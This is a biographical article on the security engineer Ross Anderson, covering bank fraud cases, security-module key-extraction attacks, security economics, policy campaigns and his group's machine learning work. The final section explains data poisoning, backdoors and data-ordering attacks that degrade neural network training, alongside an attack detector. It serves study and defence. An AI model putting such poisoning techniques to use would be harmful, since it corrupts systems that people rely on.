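# Ross Anderson (1956–2024): security engineer, policy campaigner and machine learning security researcher

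## Education, banking and the Cambridge doctorate, 1956–1995

Ross John Anderson (15 September 1956 – 28 March 2024) was a British computer scientist who studied how real systems fail under attack. He was Professor of Security Engineering at the University of Cambridge and, from 2021, also held a chair at the University of Edinburgh. He wrote *Security Engineering*, the standard textbook of the field. He also helped found the economics of information security, campaigned on technology policy, and late in life worked on attacks against machine learning models.

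Anderson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) defined security engineering as building systems that remain dependable in the face of malice, error or mischance. The work starts with a threat model, which states who might attack a system, what they can do and what they want. A bank that includes its own clerks in its threat model will spend its money differently from one that considers only codebreakers. Many of the systems Anderson examined rely on a cryptographic protocol, a fixed exchange of messages that uses encryption to achieve a goal such as authorising a payment. A protocol can fail even if nobody breaks the encryption. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Anderson described cash machines that accepted any "pay" message from the bank without checking that it was fresh, so a thief could record one and replay it until the machine was empty.

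### From mathematics to bank security

Anderson's parents were both pharmacists, and the family expected him to become a doctor. He won a place to study medicine at Glasgow but went to the science classes instead, and in October 1974 he moved to Trinity College, Cambridge, to study mathematics. He finished the three-year course in two years. According to *Ross John Anderson*, a Royal Society memoir by his former student Stajano (2025), he could not see the point of theory without applications. He spent his third year on the history and philosophy of science. This seems to have influenced his later work, since in his first important paper he borrowed Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm shift to describe the change that computer security needed.

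Between his two years of mathematics, Anderson worked for Ferranti, an electronics and defence firm in Edinburgh. He told Yost (2015), in *An Interview with Ross Anderson*, that his task was to adapt the Tornado fighter-bomber's inertial navigation set for submersibles that took divers to North Sea wellheads. The original drifted by about a mile an hour, but the divers needed accuracy to within a few yards.

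Anderson came to cryptography by accident in the early 1980s, while writing software for home computers in London. A friend had built an email cipher for an estate agent. The cipher used the password to start a random number generator and combined each output with one byte of the message. Anderson suspected that this was weak. Anyone who guessed a few bytes of the message could work out the generator's outputs for those bytes and, because the generator computed each output from the previous one by a simple fixed rule, reconstruct the rest. He went on to break a more respectable cipher from Royal Holloway, then the centre of civilian cryptography in Britain, and began selling an improved cipher of his own to firms that supplied banks.

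Barclays Bank hired him to look after the security of its cash machines and payment terminals. He stayed three years and remembered working under a dozen layers of management. In 1989 he went to Hong Kong and worked on a branch network that Standard Chartered was building for 23 Asian countries. The Barclays project employed several hundred people and the Hong Kong one about 80, and he thought Standard Chartered ran such projects much better.

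Anderson and his memoirist, Stajano, give different dates for some of these events. Anderson's CV puts Ferranti in 1974–5, which conflicts with his first year at Trinity. Stajano places it after that year, which fits Anderson's statement to Yost that he returned to Cambridge at 20. The CV also lists him as self-employed from 1984 to 1991 and omits both banks. Anderson told Mori (2024), in *Professor Ross Anderson*, that the Barclays recruiters approached him in early 1986, so Stajano's order is more likely here too.

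### The prepayment electricity meter

His next large job was for ESCOM (now Eskom), South Africa's state electricity company. It had to connect millions of homes in the black townships, but many households had no postal address or credit rating, so it could not bill them in the usual way. Anderson joined a project to design prepayment meters. The customer buys a 20-digit number at a shop and types it into the meter to turn on the power. The meter has no connection to the company's computers, so the number itself has to carry the instruction and allow the meter to check that it is genuine.

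Twenty decimal digits allow 10^20 combinations, slightly more than 2^66, so a token can hold 66 bits. The STS Association, the industry body that maintains the specification, describes the layout in its note *Token Identifier (TID)*. The token starts with a 2-bit class and a 4-bit subclass for the instruction, followed by a 4-bit random number, a 24-bit time stamp, a 16-bit amount and a 16-bit checksum. Anderson told Mori that 64 of the 66 bits are encrypted, which matches this layout if the 2-bit class is the unencrypted part.

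Anderson (2020), in *Monitoring and Metering*, a chapter of his textbook, explained where the key comes from. The vending machine holds a master "vend key" for its neighbourhood. Encrypting a meter's identity number under that key yields the key for that one meter:

K_ID = {ID}_KV

The machine encrypts the instruction under K_ID and prints the result as 20 digits. The meter, which holds the same K_ID, decrypts the digits and adds the credit. Any other meter has a different key, so decrypting them there produces nonsense. The time stamp stops the customer from using the same token twice.

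That time stamp is a 24-bit count of minutes from 1 January 1993, so it was due to return to zero after 31.9 years, on 24 November 2024. In the Mori transcript Anderson speaks of a clock that ticked in seconds, but this must be a slip, because a 24-bit count of seconds would have run out in 194 days. In the textbook he gave the unit as one minute and explained that the designers had rejected a two-minute unit because it would have made it tricky to sell several tokens for one meter at the same time. They also did not believe that the meters would still be in use after thirty years.

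The STS Association warned that once the count returned to zero, meters would reject every new token as an old one. To prevent this, each meter needed two special tokens, which changed its key and cleared its memory. The new count starts from 2014 and runs out in 2045, according to Engineering News' *Industry body pioneers awareness programme to upgrade vending systems* (2018). Somebody had to enter the special tokens at every meter in the world, which Anderson expected to cost the utilities hundreds of millions. He told Mori in March 2024 that South Africa was about half done. In October, Parker reported in *Eskom prepaid customers reminded to recode their meters before November 24* (2024) that Eskom would allow no extension. Some meters had still not been recoded when the deadline arrived, according to Enlit World's *D-day for prepay meter TID rollover*. A household that missed the deadline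 did not lose its supply at once, but it could not buy more electricity until someone recoded the meter.

Estimates of the number of meters vary widely. Anderson gave 68 million in 98 countries for December 2019, "over 400 million" in his CV of September 2023, and a hundred million in the interview six months later. The STS Association's own figure in late 2023 was about 70 million, according to Enlit World's *TID rollover countdown*, so the 400 million looks like an error.

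Anderson was more interested in how the early meters failed than in their encryption, which nobody attacked successfully. One make jumped to maximum credit whenever the voltage fell from 220 to 180 volts. Children in Soweto noticed, and soon people were throwing steel chains over the 11,000-volt feeder lines to credit a whole neighbourhood at once. The manufacturer had to remove 100,000 meters. Another make stored only the last token entered, so a customer with two used tokens could keep getting credit by entering them alternately.

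### Needham and the return to Cambridge

By 1991 a recession had left Anderson with little consulting work. He also felt like an impostor because he had advised banks on cryptography for years without taking a course in it. He had saved enough to pay for a doctorate, and he went to see Roger Needham, head of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. Needham had co-invented an influential authentication protocol and had recently published the BAN logic, a method of verifying a protocol by tracking what each party believes. Anderson applied the logic to NetCard, a smartcard payment system he was helping to design, and this work won him a research place.

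Anderson spent months on his first project, a new kind of digital signature, before a referee pointed out that Fiat and Shamir had published the idea four years earlier. Needham told him that "great research is done with a shovel, not with tweezers", and that he should find a problem nobody had touched, because a thousand mathematicians had already picked over public-key cryptography. Anderson also did without a security clearance. Needham had passed on a warning that if an academic accepted a clearance and a little consulting from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, it might claim a right to review all his later papers.

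### The cash-machine cases

Anderson found an untouched problem in 1992, when a group of bank customers sued 13 banks for £2 million over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits that they denied making. He later put their number at 2,000, though in 1993 he had written only of "hundreds of plaintiffs". The customers' lawyers hired him because he was almost the only person who understood cash machines and was not paid by a bank or its suppliers.

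The banks replied that their systems were secure, so a customer who disputed a debit must be lying, mistaken, or the victim of a friend or relative. They also argued that a computer fault would scatter false debits at random across the country, whereas most disputed debits occurred near the customer's home or work. Anderson pointed out that thefts by local branch staff would produce the same pattern.

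In the High Court the banks argued that the complaints had no common factor and should be heard individually in the small claims court. The judge agreed, and the group action collapsed. Southwark Crown Court later sentenced a man to six and a half years in prison for forging cards. Anderson dated this to 1994 when he spoke to Yost, and somewhat later when he spoke to Mori. The man had parked a furniture van beside cash machines and filmed people entering their PINs. He collected their discarded receipts, on which the banks printed the full account number, and matched them to the PINs. Anderson, who was also an expert witness at that trial, believed the man had committed most of the frauds. Stajano calls the case conclusive proof that the banks had been wrong about the common factor. It showed that money could be withdrawn without the customer's card, but it is less clear that it linked all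 the complaints, since Anderson's own enquiries had found many separate causes.

American customers had fared better. In *Judd v Citibank* a New York judge held that the bank could not simply assert that its systems were infallible, because this put an impossible burden of proof on the customer. Federal rules then required banks to refund disputed debits unless they could prove fraud. False claims cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. British banks mostly refused to pay, yet they bought more expensive security hardware than American banks did. In *Liability and Computer Security* (1994), Anderson concluded that they wanted the hardware to show due diligence when fighting customers' claims, an observation that anticipated his later work on security economics.

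### *Why Cryptosystems Fail*

Anderson published what he had learned in November 1993. He had interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read the statements of victims and searched the literature. Most of the frauds he found needed no technical sophistication:

- A clerk in Hastings issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe her, and caught him only because he confessed.
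- One make of cash machine paid out ten banknotes when anyone entered a certain 14-digit test sequence. A bank printed the sequence in its branch manual.
- A small institution gave every customer the same PIN through a programming error, and did not notice for some time.
- A large British bank wrote each customer's PIN, encrypted, on the card's magnetic strip. A thief could overwrite the account number on his own card with somebody else's, enter his own PIN, and empty the other account.

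He also estimated how often the systems went wrong. In June 1992 a Treasury minister had claimed that errors affected at most two transactions in three million. The figure rose under pressure from the litigation to 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's "best guess" was 1 in 10,000. A customer who uses a cash machine every week for 50 years makes 2,600 withdrawals, so at that rate about one such customer in four would experience an error.

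Anderson's explanation was that the industry had adopted the wrong threat model. Banks had hired their first cryptographers from government, and these recruits brought military assumptions with them. They based the system's security on keeping the PIN secret and prepared for attackers as skilled as an intelligence agency. They also assumed that bank staff would know how to use the equipment. Anderson wrote in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* that designers had concentrated on "what could possibly go wrong, rather than on what was likely to". Only two of the weaknesses he listed in encryption products had led to actual losses, and he thought both could just as well be counted as implementation mistakes.

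He contrasted this with aviation, where investigators publish the causes of every crash and pilots, manufacturers and regulators learn from them. Banks and governments hid their failures, so designers never found out they were solving the wrong problem. He wanted specifications to list every known way a system could fail, and certifiers to test whether people of ordinary skill could operate it.

Anderson was working for one side in a lawsuit and left some of the banks unnamed. He collected cases where he could find them, so they cannot be used to measure the share of fraud due to each cause, and he might have missed very skilful attacks that left no trace. But a few well-documented cases were enough to disprove the banks' claim that such things could not happen at all.

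### John Munden and the hostile expert

John Munden was a police constable near Cambridge with nineteen years' service. In September 1992 he came home from holiday, found six withdrawals totalling £460 that he did not recognise, and complained to the Halifax Building Society. The Halifax was satisfied that its computers were secure and reported him for attempted fraud.

Most of what is known about the trial comes from Anderson, who was the defence expert. In *Card Fraud and Computer Evidence* (1994), he reported that the Halifax's technical witness had written the original system in 1971 and still ran it. The witness had checked the mainframe's records for faults, found none, and investigated no further. He had not looked into any of the society's 150 to 200 other unresolved disputes. He insisted that no system programmer could access the encryption software. Anderson testified that programmers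 could extract keys from software, and that this was why the network standards called for secure hardware. The magistrates still convicted Munden in February 1994.

Shortly before the appeal, the prosecution produced a long report from the Halifax's accountants declaring the systems secure. The defence obtained a court order letting Anderson examine them and tried for nine months to have it enforced, without success. The judge then excluded the prosecution's computer evidence. As Anderson recounted in *John Munden is acquitted at last!* (1996), the judge held that common justice required the defence to have access to test the computers. The case collapsed, and nobody ever established where the £460 went.

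Anderson's best-known principle is that anyone who designs or certifies a system whose records may be used in court should expect "a hostile expert" to examine every part of it. He published it in 1994, while Munden's conviction still stood, and drew it from other trials, although Stajano presents it as a lesson of Munden's case. In one trial, at Plymouth, a bank testified that a withdrawal was impossible without the victim's own card and PIN, then refused to hand over its security manuals, and the defendant, Norma Hendy, was acquitted. In another, at Bristol, two men accused of plotting to forge cards threatened to call a banking expert to testify that their plan could never have worked. Anderson admitted that demanding disclosure helps the guilty as much as the innocent, and Scotland Yard's organised crime squad had complained about it.

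In 2008 a Birmingham judge found no case to answer against Jane Badger, a police employee whom the bank Egg had accused of fraud after she queried cash-machine debits. Anderson noted the resemblance to the Munden case in *Justice, in one case at least* (2008), a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog.

### The doctorate

Anderson wrote his dissertation in under two months by joining papers he had already published on cash-machine fraud, attacks on ciphers, and protocols. He later called it "a bit of a pastiche". Its unifying argument was that robustness in cryptographic protocols comes from explicitness. A designer should state exactly what the system relies on and which checks it must make before it accepts a result as correct. The bank that put encrypted PINs on its cards had broken this rule. Its machines checked that the PIN matched the card, but not that it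 belonged to the account. Visa recommended combining the account number with the PIN before encrypting, which makes the link explicit. Cambridge approved the doctorate and appointed him to a lectureship in 1995.

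## Research, textbook and policy campaigns at Cambridge, 1995–2018

Anderson rose from lecturer to reader in 2000 and became Professor of Security Engineering in October 2003. He followed Needham's advice to recruit the best people to his research group and let them work on whatever excited them. His students' subjects ranged from copyright marks to smartcards, and in one experiment they unlocked a chip by firing a £20 camera flashgun at it through a microscope.

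### Serpent

In about 1997 the US standards agency NIST opened a contest to replace DES, the American encryption standard of the 1970s, whose keys had become too short. NIST wanted something faster than DES and more secure than triple DES, which applies DES three times. Anderson entered a cipher called Serpent, which he designed with Eli Biham and Lars Knudsen. Ciphers of this type scramble a block of data in repeated rounds, and extra rounds make them slower but harder to break. Serpent's designers put security first and gave it 32 rounds.

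Serpent came second of fifteen candidates. At the final conference the Belgian cipher Rijndael received 87 votes and Serpent 59, by the count in Anderson's CV, and the US government then chose Rijndael. Anderson told Mori that he and his colleagues had taken the brief too literally, and that Serpent would have run twice as fast and might have won if they had cut it to 16 rounds for the second phase. He did not want to spend his life as "the guy who got silver in the encryption Olympics" and turned to other subjects.

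### The IBM 4758

Banks keep their most important keys in a security module, a tamper-resistant computer that uses the keys on request but is not supposed to reveal them. The bank's other computers control it through a programming interface, which is a fixed list of commands. Researchers had learned to verify protocols of three to five messages, but these modules accepted dozens or hundreds of commands, in any order. In 2000 Anderson suggested that such complexity must produce weaknesses. He gave a new student, Mike Bond, the manual for one module and told him to find the bug. Bond's first discovery was a false alarm, but he found a real bug a week later.

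Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, gave a simple example from an older device, the Visa Security Module. When a bank installed a cash machine, two employees each carried half the information needed to make its key, so that neither could know the key alone. The module combined these two shares with exclusive-or (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. It handled the shares in encrypted form, shown here by braces:

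{K1}, {K2} → {K1 ⊕ K2}

But a programmer could submit the same share twice:

{K1}, {K1} → {K1 ⊕ K1} = {0}

Any string combined with itself gives all zeros, so the programmer now had a valid key whose value he knew. Another command encrypted the bank's PIN key under any cash-machine key. Although every command worked as its designers intended, he could get the PIN key encrypted under the zero key, decrypt it on his own computer and calculate any customer's PIN.

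The IBM 4758 was a much stronger device. It cost about $4,000 and had a protective membrane and sensors for temperature and X-rays. Its hardware and built-in software were certified to the highest level of the US standard for such devices. IBM supplied it with free banking software that had about 150 commands, and Bond and Anderson found a way to extract the software's keys.

The keys they wanted were for triple DES and consisted of two 56-bit halves. Trying every possible pair was out of the question. However, for compatibility with older equipment, the software would also generate keys with two identical halves, which were no stronger than ordinary DES. The attack had three steps:

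1. The attacker generates 65,536 (2^16) of these weak keys and has the device encrypt the same test message under each.
2. He tries DES keys on his own hardware until he has matched two of the results. Finding one particular key takes about 2^55 attempts, but with 65,536 targets he needs only about 2^40 to find two.
3. The software does not check that the two halves of a key belong together. He therefore swaps halves between the two keys he has found, which gives him a full-strength key with a known value, and tells the device to export its other keys encrypted under that one.

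Clayton and Bond (2003) carried out the attack in a simulated bank. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), a set of web pages about the work, listed the requirements: 20 minutes with the device, one employee's permission to combine key parts, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. The attack required an insider, who could act alone.

Anderson told Mori that he had given IBM ten months' notice. About two weeks before publication, he happened to sit at lunch beside the head of IBM's banking services for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and asked how the fix was going. "What fix?" the man replied. IBM's hardware team in North Carolina and its software team in New York had spent the ten months arguing over whose fault it was.

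IBM had proposed a remedy after reading an early draft of Bond and Anderson's May 2001 paper, which explains why the remedy would be hard to make work. But according to the University of Cambridge's web pages, IBM's software team had known of this type of attack for almost a year, and the company's September 2001 manual gave no sign of a fix.

The Cambridge group published the working attack on 8 November 2001. IBM answered that the attack would be infeasible in a real bank, where other controls should stop an insider from running his own programs and copying the results. On 5 February 2002 it released corrected software, under which the person who checked a new key could no longer alter it. In a message from IBM to the Bugtraq security mailing list, Arnold (2002) added that nobody had reported a real attack by this method.

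Anderson later boasted of breaking a "certified unbreakable device", which slightly overstates the result. The certificate did not cover the banking software, and the hardware was not breached, as acknowledged on the University of Cambridge pages. The complaint there was that only a very knowledgeable bank would see that the certificate excluded the software it used.

Bond and Anderson found further weaknesses of this kind while acting as defence experts in another dispute over phantom withdrawals. Citibank asked the High Court to forbid disclosure. Anderson wrote to the judge to object, but the court imposed a slightly milder order than Citibank had requested.

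### Security economics

The cash-machine cases had left Anderson puzzled that American banks spent less on security than British banks, even though they bore more of the cost of card fraud. In May 2000 he raised this with Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley who later joined Google. They talked for about an hour in Varian's parked car and missed most of a conference reception. Anderson told Mori that this happened in 2001, but *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012), a history he wrote while consulting his old emails, gives May 2000.

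Varian suggested that the British banks were a case of moral hazard, which arises when people take less care because somebody else will bear the loss. Anderson was then finishing his textbook and found that incentives connected many of its case histories. He collected the economic arguments in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), where he argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do.

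The paper began by comparing banks in different countries. American banks carried the burden of proof in disputes with customers, so they had a reason to prevent fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden fell on the customer, and banks became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. These banks spent more on security than American banks but achieved less, which fits Anderson's earlier suspicion that British banks bought hardware partly to look diligent in court. The countries' banking systems also differed in other ways, so the burden of proof may not account for all of the difference. But the difference is hard to explain by technology alone, because the banks ran similar machines.

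In general, trouble is likely when the people who could protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails. *Economics of Information Security* (2005) gives the further example of hospital record systems, which administrators specified and which handled billing well but protected patients' privacy badly. The same problem arises when criminals use thousands of hijacked home computers to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might spend $100 to protect it, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used against Amazon. Varian proposed charging the network operators that carried the hostile traffic, because they could put pressure on their users.

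Anderson next asked why software companies sold products with such poor security. His explanation, which drew on a book by Varian and Carl Shapiro, went as follows:

1. Many information products become more valuable as more people use them. Customers prefer the operating system with the most programs, and programmers write for the one with the most customers.
2. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce and later copies almost nothing. Competition on price therefore pushes revenue towards zero, and a firm needs some other way to hold its customers.
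3. Customers who have invested in one system find it expensive to leave.

Together these effects tend to give most of the market to one firm, so being first matters more than getting everything right. Anderson summed up the resulting policy as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational. A company competing for the market also has to attract programmers, and strict security controls make their work harder, so it leaves the controls out or makes them easy to bypass. Once it dominates the market, it can add security, though often of a kind that locks customers in more tightly.

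Buyers cannot easily correct this, because they cannot tell good security from bad. Anderson illustrated the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a used-car market with 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. If only the sellers know which is which, buyers will at first offer about $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers find only bad ones and the price drops to $1,000. Official certification ought to help buyers, but under the international scheme, the Common Criteria, the manufacturer chose and paid the evaluator, so it could shop around for whoever asked the fewest questions.

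In the paper, Anderson also compared an attacker and a defender testing a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing on average to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find one bug. Anderson wrote that a defender who tests for 10 million hours a year would find 100,000 bugs but have only a 10% chance of finding the attacker's. On his own assumptions the figures should be 10,000 and 1%, so the defender is even worse off than he said.

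A conference referee rejected the paper with the comment "This paper contains no mathematics, send it to a management conference". Anderson could not remember which conference it was, but Stajano names the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The comment was partly fair, since the paper had examples and some arithmetic but no formal model and little data. Operating-system researchers liked it much better when Anderson presented it in Banff in October 2001. Many of them had spent decades failing to persuade large companies to build secure systems, and the paper gave one reason for that failure. About 17 people came when he presented it again in December.

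Anderson and Varian held the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security at Berkeley in June 2002, with 40 or 50 participants. Attendance doubled the next year, helped by a public row over "trusted computing", a plan by Microsoft, Intel and others to add a security chip to every PC. Anderson argued that the plan was better suited to locking in customers than to protecting them. By 2012 the workshop was drawing more than 100 people.

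Later researchers supplied some of the missing data, as Anderson described in his history. Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy certificate were more likely to invade users' privacy than those without one, which supports the argument about certification. Anderson's student Andy Ozment studied bug reports and found that software did improve with age, so the supply of bugs is more limited than the calculation might suggest. In 2012 Anderson and seven colleagues estimated the cost of online crime, after a defence contractor had put it at £27 billion a year for Britain alone. Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, had sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010 and earned its operators about $3.5 million. Fighting spam cost the world about $1 billion a year, so each dollar Rustock's operators earned cost everyone else about $100. Because a few gangs did much of the damage,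 the group recommended spending more on arresting them.

### *Security Engineering*

Anderson began the textbook *Security Engineering* in 1999 by rewriting his lecture notes and case studies for a general technical audience. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* had been a great success, and Anderson wanted a book that would cover the rest of security in the same way. He wrote for research students and for working engineers who suddenly had to make a system secure. The draft (Anderson, 2000) opens with four places that need protection: a bank, an air force base, a hospital and a home.

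The book argues that most systems fail because people use sound mechanisms wrongly. An engineer therefore has to consider the staff, the users and their incentives along with the encryption. Anderson taught this through case histories, including cash machines, prepayment meters, nuclear command and burglar alarms. He described the changes between editions on his personal website, *Ross Anderson*:

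| Edition | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The original case studies and the first economic arguments |
| 2008 | A fuller treatment of economics, and the psychology of security |
| 2020 | Phones, cloud services and social media; safety and long-term patching in cars and medical devices; cybercriminals, and the state capabilities that Edward Snowden's leaks revealed |

The third edition was his main project in 2020, when he and his students also published several attacks on machine learning systems. He made the first two editions free online and arranged for the third to be free from 2024.

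### Medical records and key escrow

Anderson's first large policy campaign was about the privacy of medical records. In 1995 the National Health Service wanted a single electronic record for each patient that all its staff could read. The British Medical Association opposed this and hired Anderson as an adviser. The security policy he wrote for it, published in January 1996, made access depend on the patient's consent. As he had with the banks, he looked for the attacks people actually used. The most common was a telephone call from a private investigator pretending to have a right to the information.

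The dispute over key escrow was larger. Escrow would require a third party to hold copies of encryption keys so that the state could obtain them. In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to introduce it through the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency had designed for telephones, and the British government later considered its own scheme. The governments had a serious argument that escrow would only preserve an existing power. Police and intelligence agencies had long intercepted communications under legal authority, and strong encryption could stop them from reading messages they had a warrant to intercept.

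Anderson argued in 1995 that police learned mostly from traffic analysis, the study of who contacted whom and when, which did not require anyone's encryption keys. In 1997 he and other leading cryptographers wrote a report on the risks of key escrow, which they presented to the US Senate and later to a House of Commons committee. A central objection to escrow was that a store of keys would attract criminals and dishonest insiders. Anderson's work on banks had shown how often insiders got around controls of this kind. It could not show how many investigations would fail without escrow, and on that question the two sides were weighing different harms.

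In 1998 Anderson, Needham and the privacy campaigner Caspar Bowden founded the Foundation for Information Policy Research, a think tank that explained technology to politicians and the press. Anderson chaired it and said its enemy was "ignorance rather than the government of the day".

One of the campaign's better tactics was to publish a book that the government's proposed law would have banned. The law would have required licences for certification authorities, the organisations that vouch for the owner of an encryption key. Anderson and his colleagues printed a directory of important keys, which made them a certification authority. They took the threatened ban to the Culture Secretary, Chris Smith, and got the issue onto the Cabinet's agenda.

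By Anderson's account, the foundation helped to change three laws:

- **Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act (2000).** The original bill would have let police obtain a complete history of anyone's web browsing without a warrant. The House of Lords limited this to the machines a person had contacted, leaving out the individual pages.
- **Export Control Act (2002).** The bill would have given ministers the power to review scientific papers before publication. The Lords defeated the government on this by 150 votes to 108.
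- **EU directive on enforcing intellectual property (2004).** The foundation joined supermarkets, phone companies and makers of generic drugs to remove criminal penalties for patent infringement. The campaign also led to European Digital Rights, a federation of campaign groups.

The foundation lost other campaigns. The powers act still became law, and the Investigatory Powers Bill of 2016 passed through Parliament intact despite the foundation's opposition. After Snowden's disclosures, British and American leaders again called for access to encrypted data, and Anderson and his co-authors responded in 2015 by updating their 1997 report.

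*Database State* (2009), which he wrote with colleagues for the Joseph Rowntree Reform Trust, examined whether large public databases in Britain were safe, private and legal. It concluded that several almost certainly broke European law. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats promised to scrap or change some of them, and their coalition abolished identity cards and ContactPoint, a national database of children, after the 2010 election. A review by Eileen Munro, another member of the foundation, ended a second children's database, so the report was one influence among several. Anderson complained that the centralisation of health records continued under a new name.

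### Academic freedom and the banks

Anderson founded the Campaign for Cambridge Freedoms to oppose the university's proposal to take ownership of most intellectual property its academics created, from patents to books based on lecture notes. His own *Security Engineering* was such a book. He won election to the university's Council in 2003. Under the policy that finally passed, academics kept their copyright and the university received a share of patent royalties.

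His group also used its blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, to explain new papers to readers outside the field, comment on policy, and answer companies and ministers without waiting for a journal. By 2008 Anderson was using it to follow bank disputes, including the Jane Badger case, which he reported that year. He also liveblogged conferences.

In 2010 the group showed that a thief could use a stolen chip card with any PIN by placing a device between the card and the shop's terminal. Omar Choudary, a master's student, included operational details of the flaws in his dissertation, and the card industry's trade association demanded that the dissertation be removed. Anderson refused publicly and bluntly. Stajano remembered the episode as typical of Anderson's willingness to defend people with less power.

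### Workshops, the Cybercrime Centre and honours

Anderson often started a new subject by gathering the few people already working on it. He founded a workshop on fast encryption software in 1993 and another on hidden information in 1996, during a six-month research programme in Cambridge. In 2008, after the economics workshop, he set up Security and Human Behaviour with Schneier and the behavioural economist Alessandro Acquisti. They limited attendance to about 60 so that people could argue properly. Guests included psychologists, anthropologists, philosophers and a couple of magicians.

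The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre opened in 2015 under Anderson's former student Richard Clayton. Anderson told Mori that researchers had previously obtained crime data by drinking beer with someone from an antivirus company and then signing a confidentiality agreement, so nobody else could check or extend their results. The centre collected spam, malware and messages from criminal forums and licensed them to other academics. By September 2023, more than 300 researchers at over 80 universities were using the data. Most licensees were not computer scientists, so the group built a search engine to help them.

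Needham had warned Anderson that the Royal Society was biased against engineers and that he shouldn't count on being elected. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering both elected him in 2009. He received the Louis D. Brandeis Privacy Award in 2012, an innovation award from the Association for Computing Machinery's security group in 2015, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Pioneer Award in 2016. He also won the Lovelace Medal, Britain's highest award in computing. His CV lists it under 2016, but his website, Stajano and Mori give 2015.

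## Attacks on machine learning systems, 2018–2024

Anderson's group published its first defence for neural networks in 2018. A neural network computes its answer through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. To train a network to recognise animals, engineers show it labelled photographs in small batches, measure its error (the "loss") on each batch, and change every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent, takes the batches in random order. One pass through the training data is called an epoch, and training may take a hundred or more epochs.

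An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained network err, often in a way no person would notice. Teams led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio independently discovered these in 2013. Szegedy's team also found that an example made for one network often fools another, so an attacker can develop examples on their own model. Blaine Nelson and colleagues had already used data poisoning, which interferes with a model's training to make it misbehave, against a spam filter in 2008. In 2017 Gu and colleagues planted a "backdoor" by adding marked images to the training data, so that the network gave a chosen answer whenever the mark appeared.

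Anderson entered an established field in which most attacks made models give wrong answers or leak their training data. His group's most original work was on availability attacks, which make a system slow, costly or unusable, and on the ordinary software around a model.

Bosch, a German company that makes machine vision systems for cars, funded Anderson's student Ilia Shumailov, as Anderson explained in his 2021 lecture *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*. Shumailov became his main collaborator on machine learning. Making a vision network harder to fool also made it perform worse on ordinary images. Anderson asked whether detecting attacks and raising an alarm might be enough, provided the attacks were rare and hard to repeat on a large scale.

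### The Taboo Trap

Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2018), in *The Taboo Trap*, trained a network to avoid certain internal values and treated any such value as a sign of attack. Anderson compared it to bringing up children with beautiful manners. If they come home from school using rude words, their parents know they have been in bad company. The method has four steps:

1. Run the training data through the network and record the highest activations in each layer.
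2. Use these records to set a ceiling for each layer.
3. Retrain the network with a penalty for exceeding the ceilings, so that total loss = ordinary loss + λ × penalty, where λ sets the weight of the penalty.
4. When the network is in use, raise an alarm if any activation exceeds its ceiling.

The last step is a simple comparison, which suits cheap, battery-powered devices. The group tested the idea on three small image-recognition networks and kept false alarms on ordinary images below 1%. They compared it with two earlier detectors on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They used two attacks, one that altered the image in a single step and the stronger DeepFool, which refined its changes repeatedly.

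| Detector | Single-step attack caught | DeepFool caught | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo Trap | 99% | 14% | None |
| MagNet | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| SafetyNet | 92–98% | 82–92% | 23 to 36 times the network's own |

The 99% applies to a single-step attack that changed the image greatly. On a larger network for colour photographs, the faintest single-step attack in the tests cut accuracy from about 95% to 60%, and the trap caught only 1% of the images that fooled the network. Shumailov and colleagues accepted that a patient attacker could break the defence, but they wanted to stop low-effort attacks that could be used against thousands of devices at once. MagNet did much better with a fifth more computation, so the case for the Taboo Trap depends on how much computing power the device can spare.

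They also borrowed a principle from cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A manufacturer could give each product line a different set of taboos as its key and replace the set after an attack. On the digit network, the three sets the group tried caught between 61% and 94% of the inputs from one repeated attack, but no more than 12% of those from DeepFool. The tests showed that different taboos stop different attacks, but not that an attacker who had learned to evade one set would fail against the next.

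### Data ordering attacks

An alarm built in during training is little use if the attacker can interfere with the training. Large datasets often pass through several departments or firms before reaching the data centre. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker somewhere along this route would have to alter the data or its labels. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed that changing the order of the data could be enough.

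The reason is visible in the formula for the weights θ after one epoch:

θ_end = θ_start − η Σ g_j + η² Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k + smaller terms

Here η is the size of each step, g_j is the slope of the loss on batch j, and H_j describes how that slope changes as the weights move. The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on the order because it pairs each batch with those before it. With random ordering, these effects tend not to push training in any particular direction, but an attacker can arrange the batches so that they do.

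In the main experiments, the attacker could see the data but not the network, so he trained a smaller network on the same data and used its errors to choose an order. The target, a standard network that sorted small photographs into ten classes, normally classified 90.5% of new photographs correctly. Reordering whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%, and rearranging individual photographs among the batches reduced it to between 26% and 31%. The network achieved those last scores during the first pass through the training data, when the attacker was still only collecting data, and afterwards it did little better than guessing.

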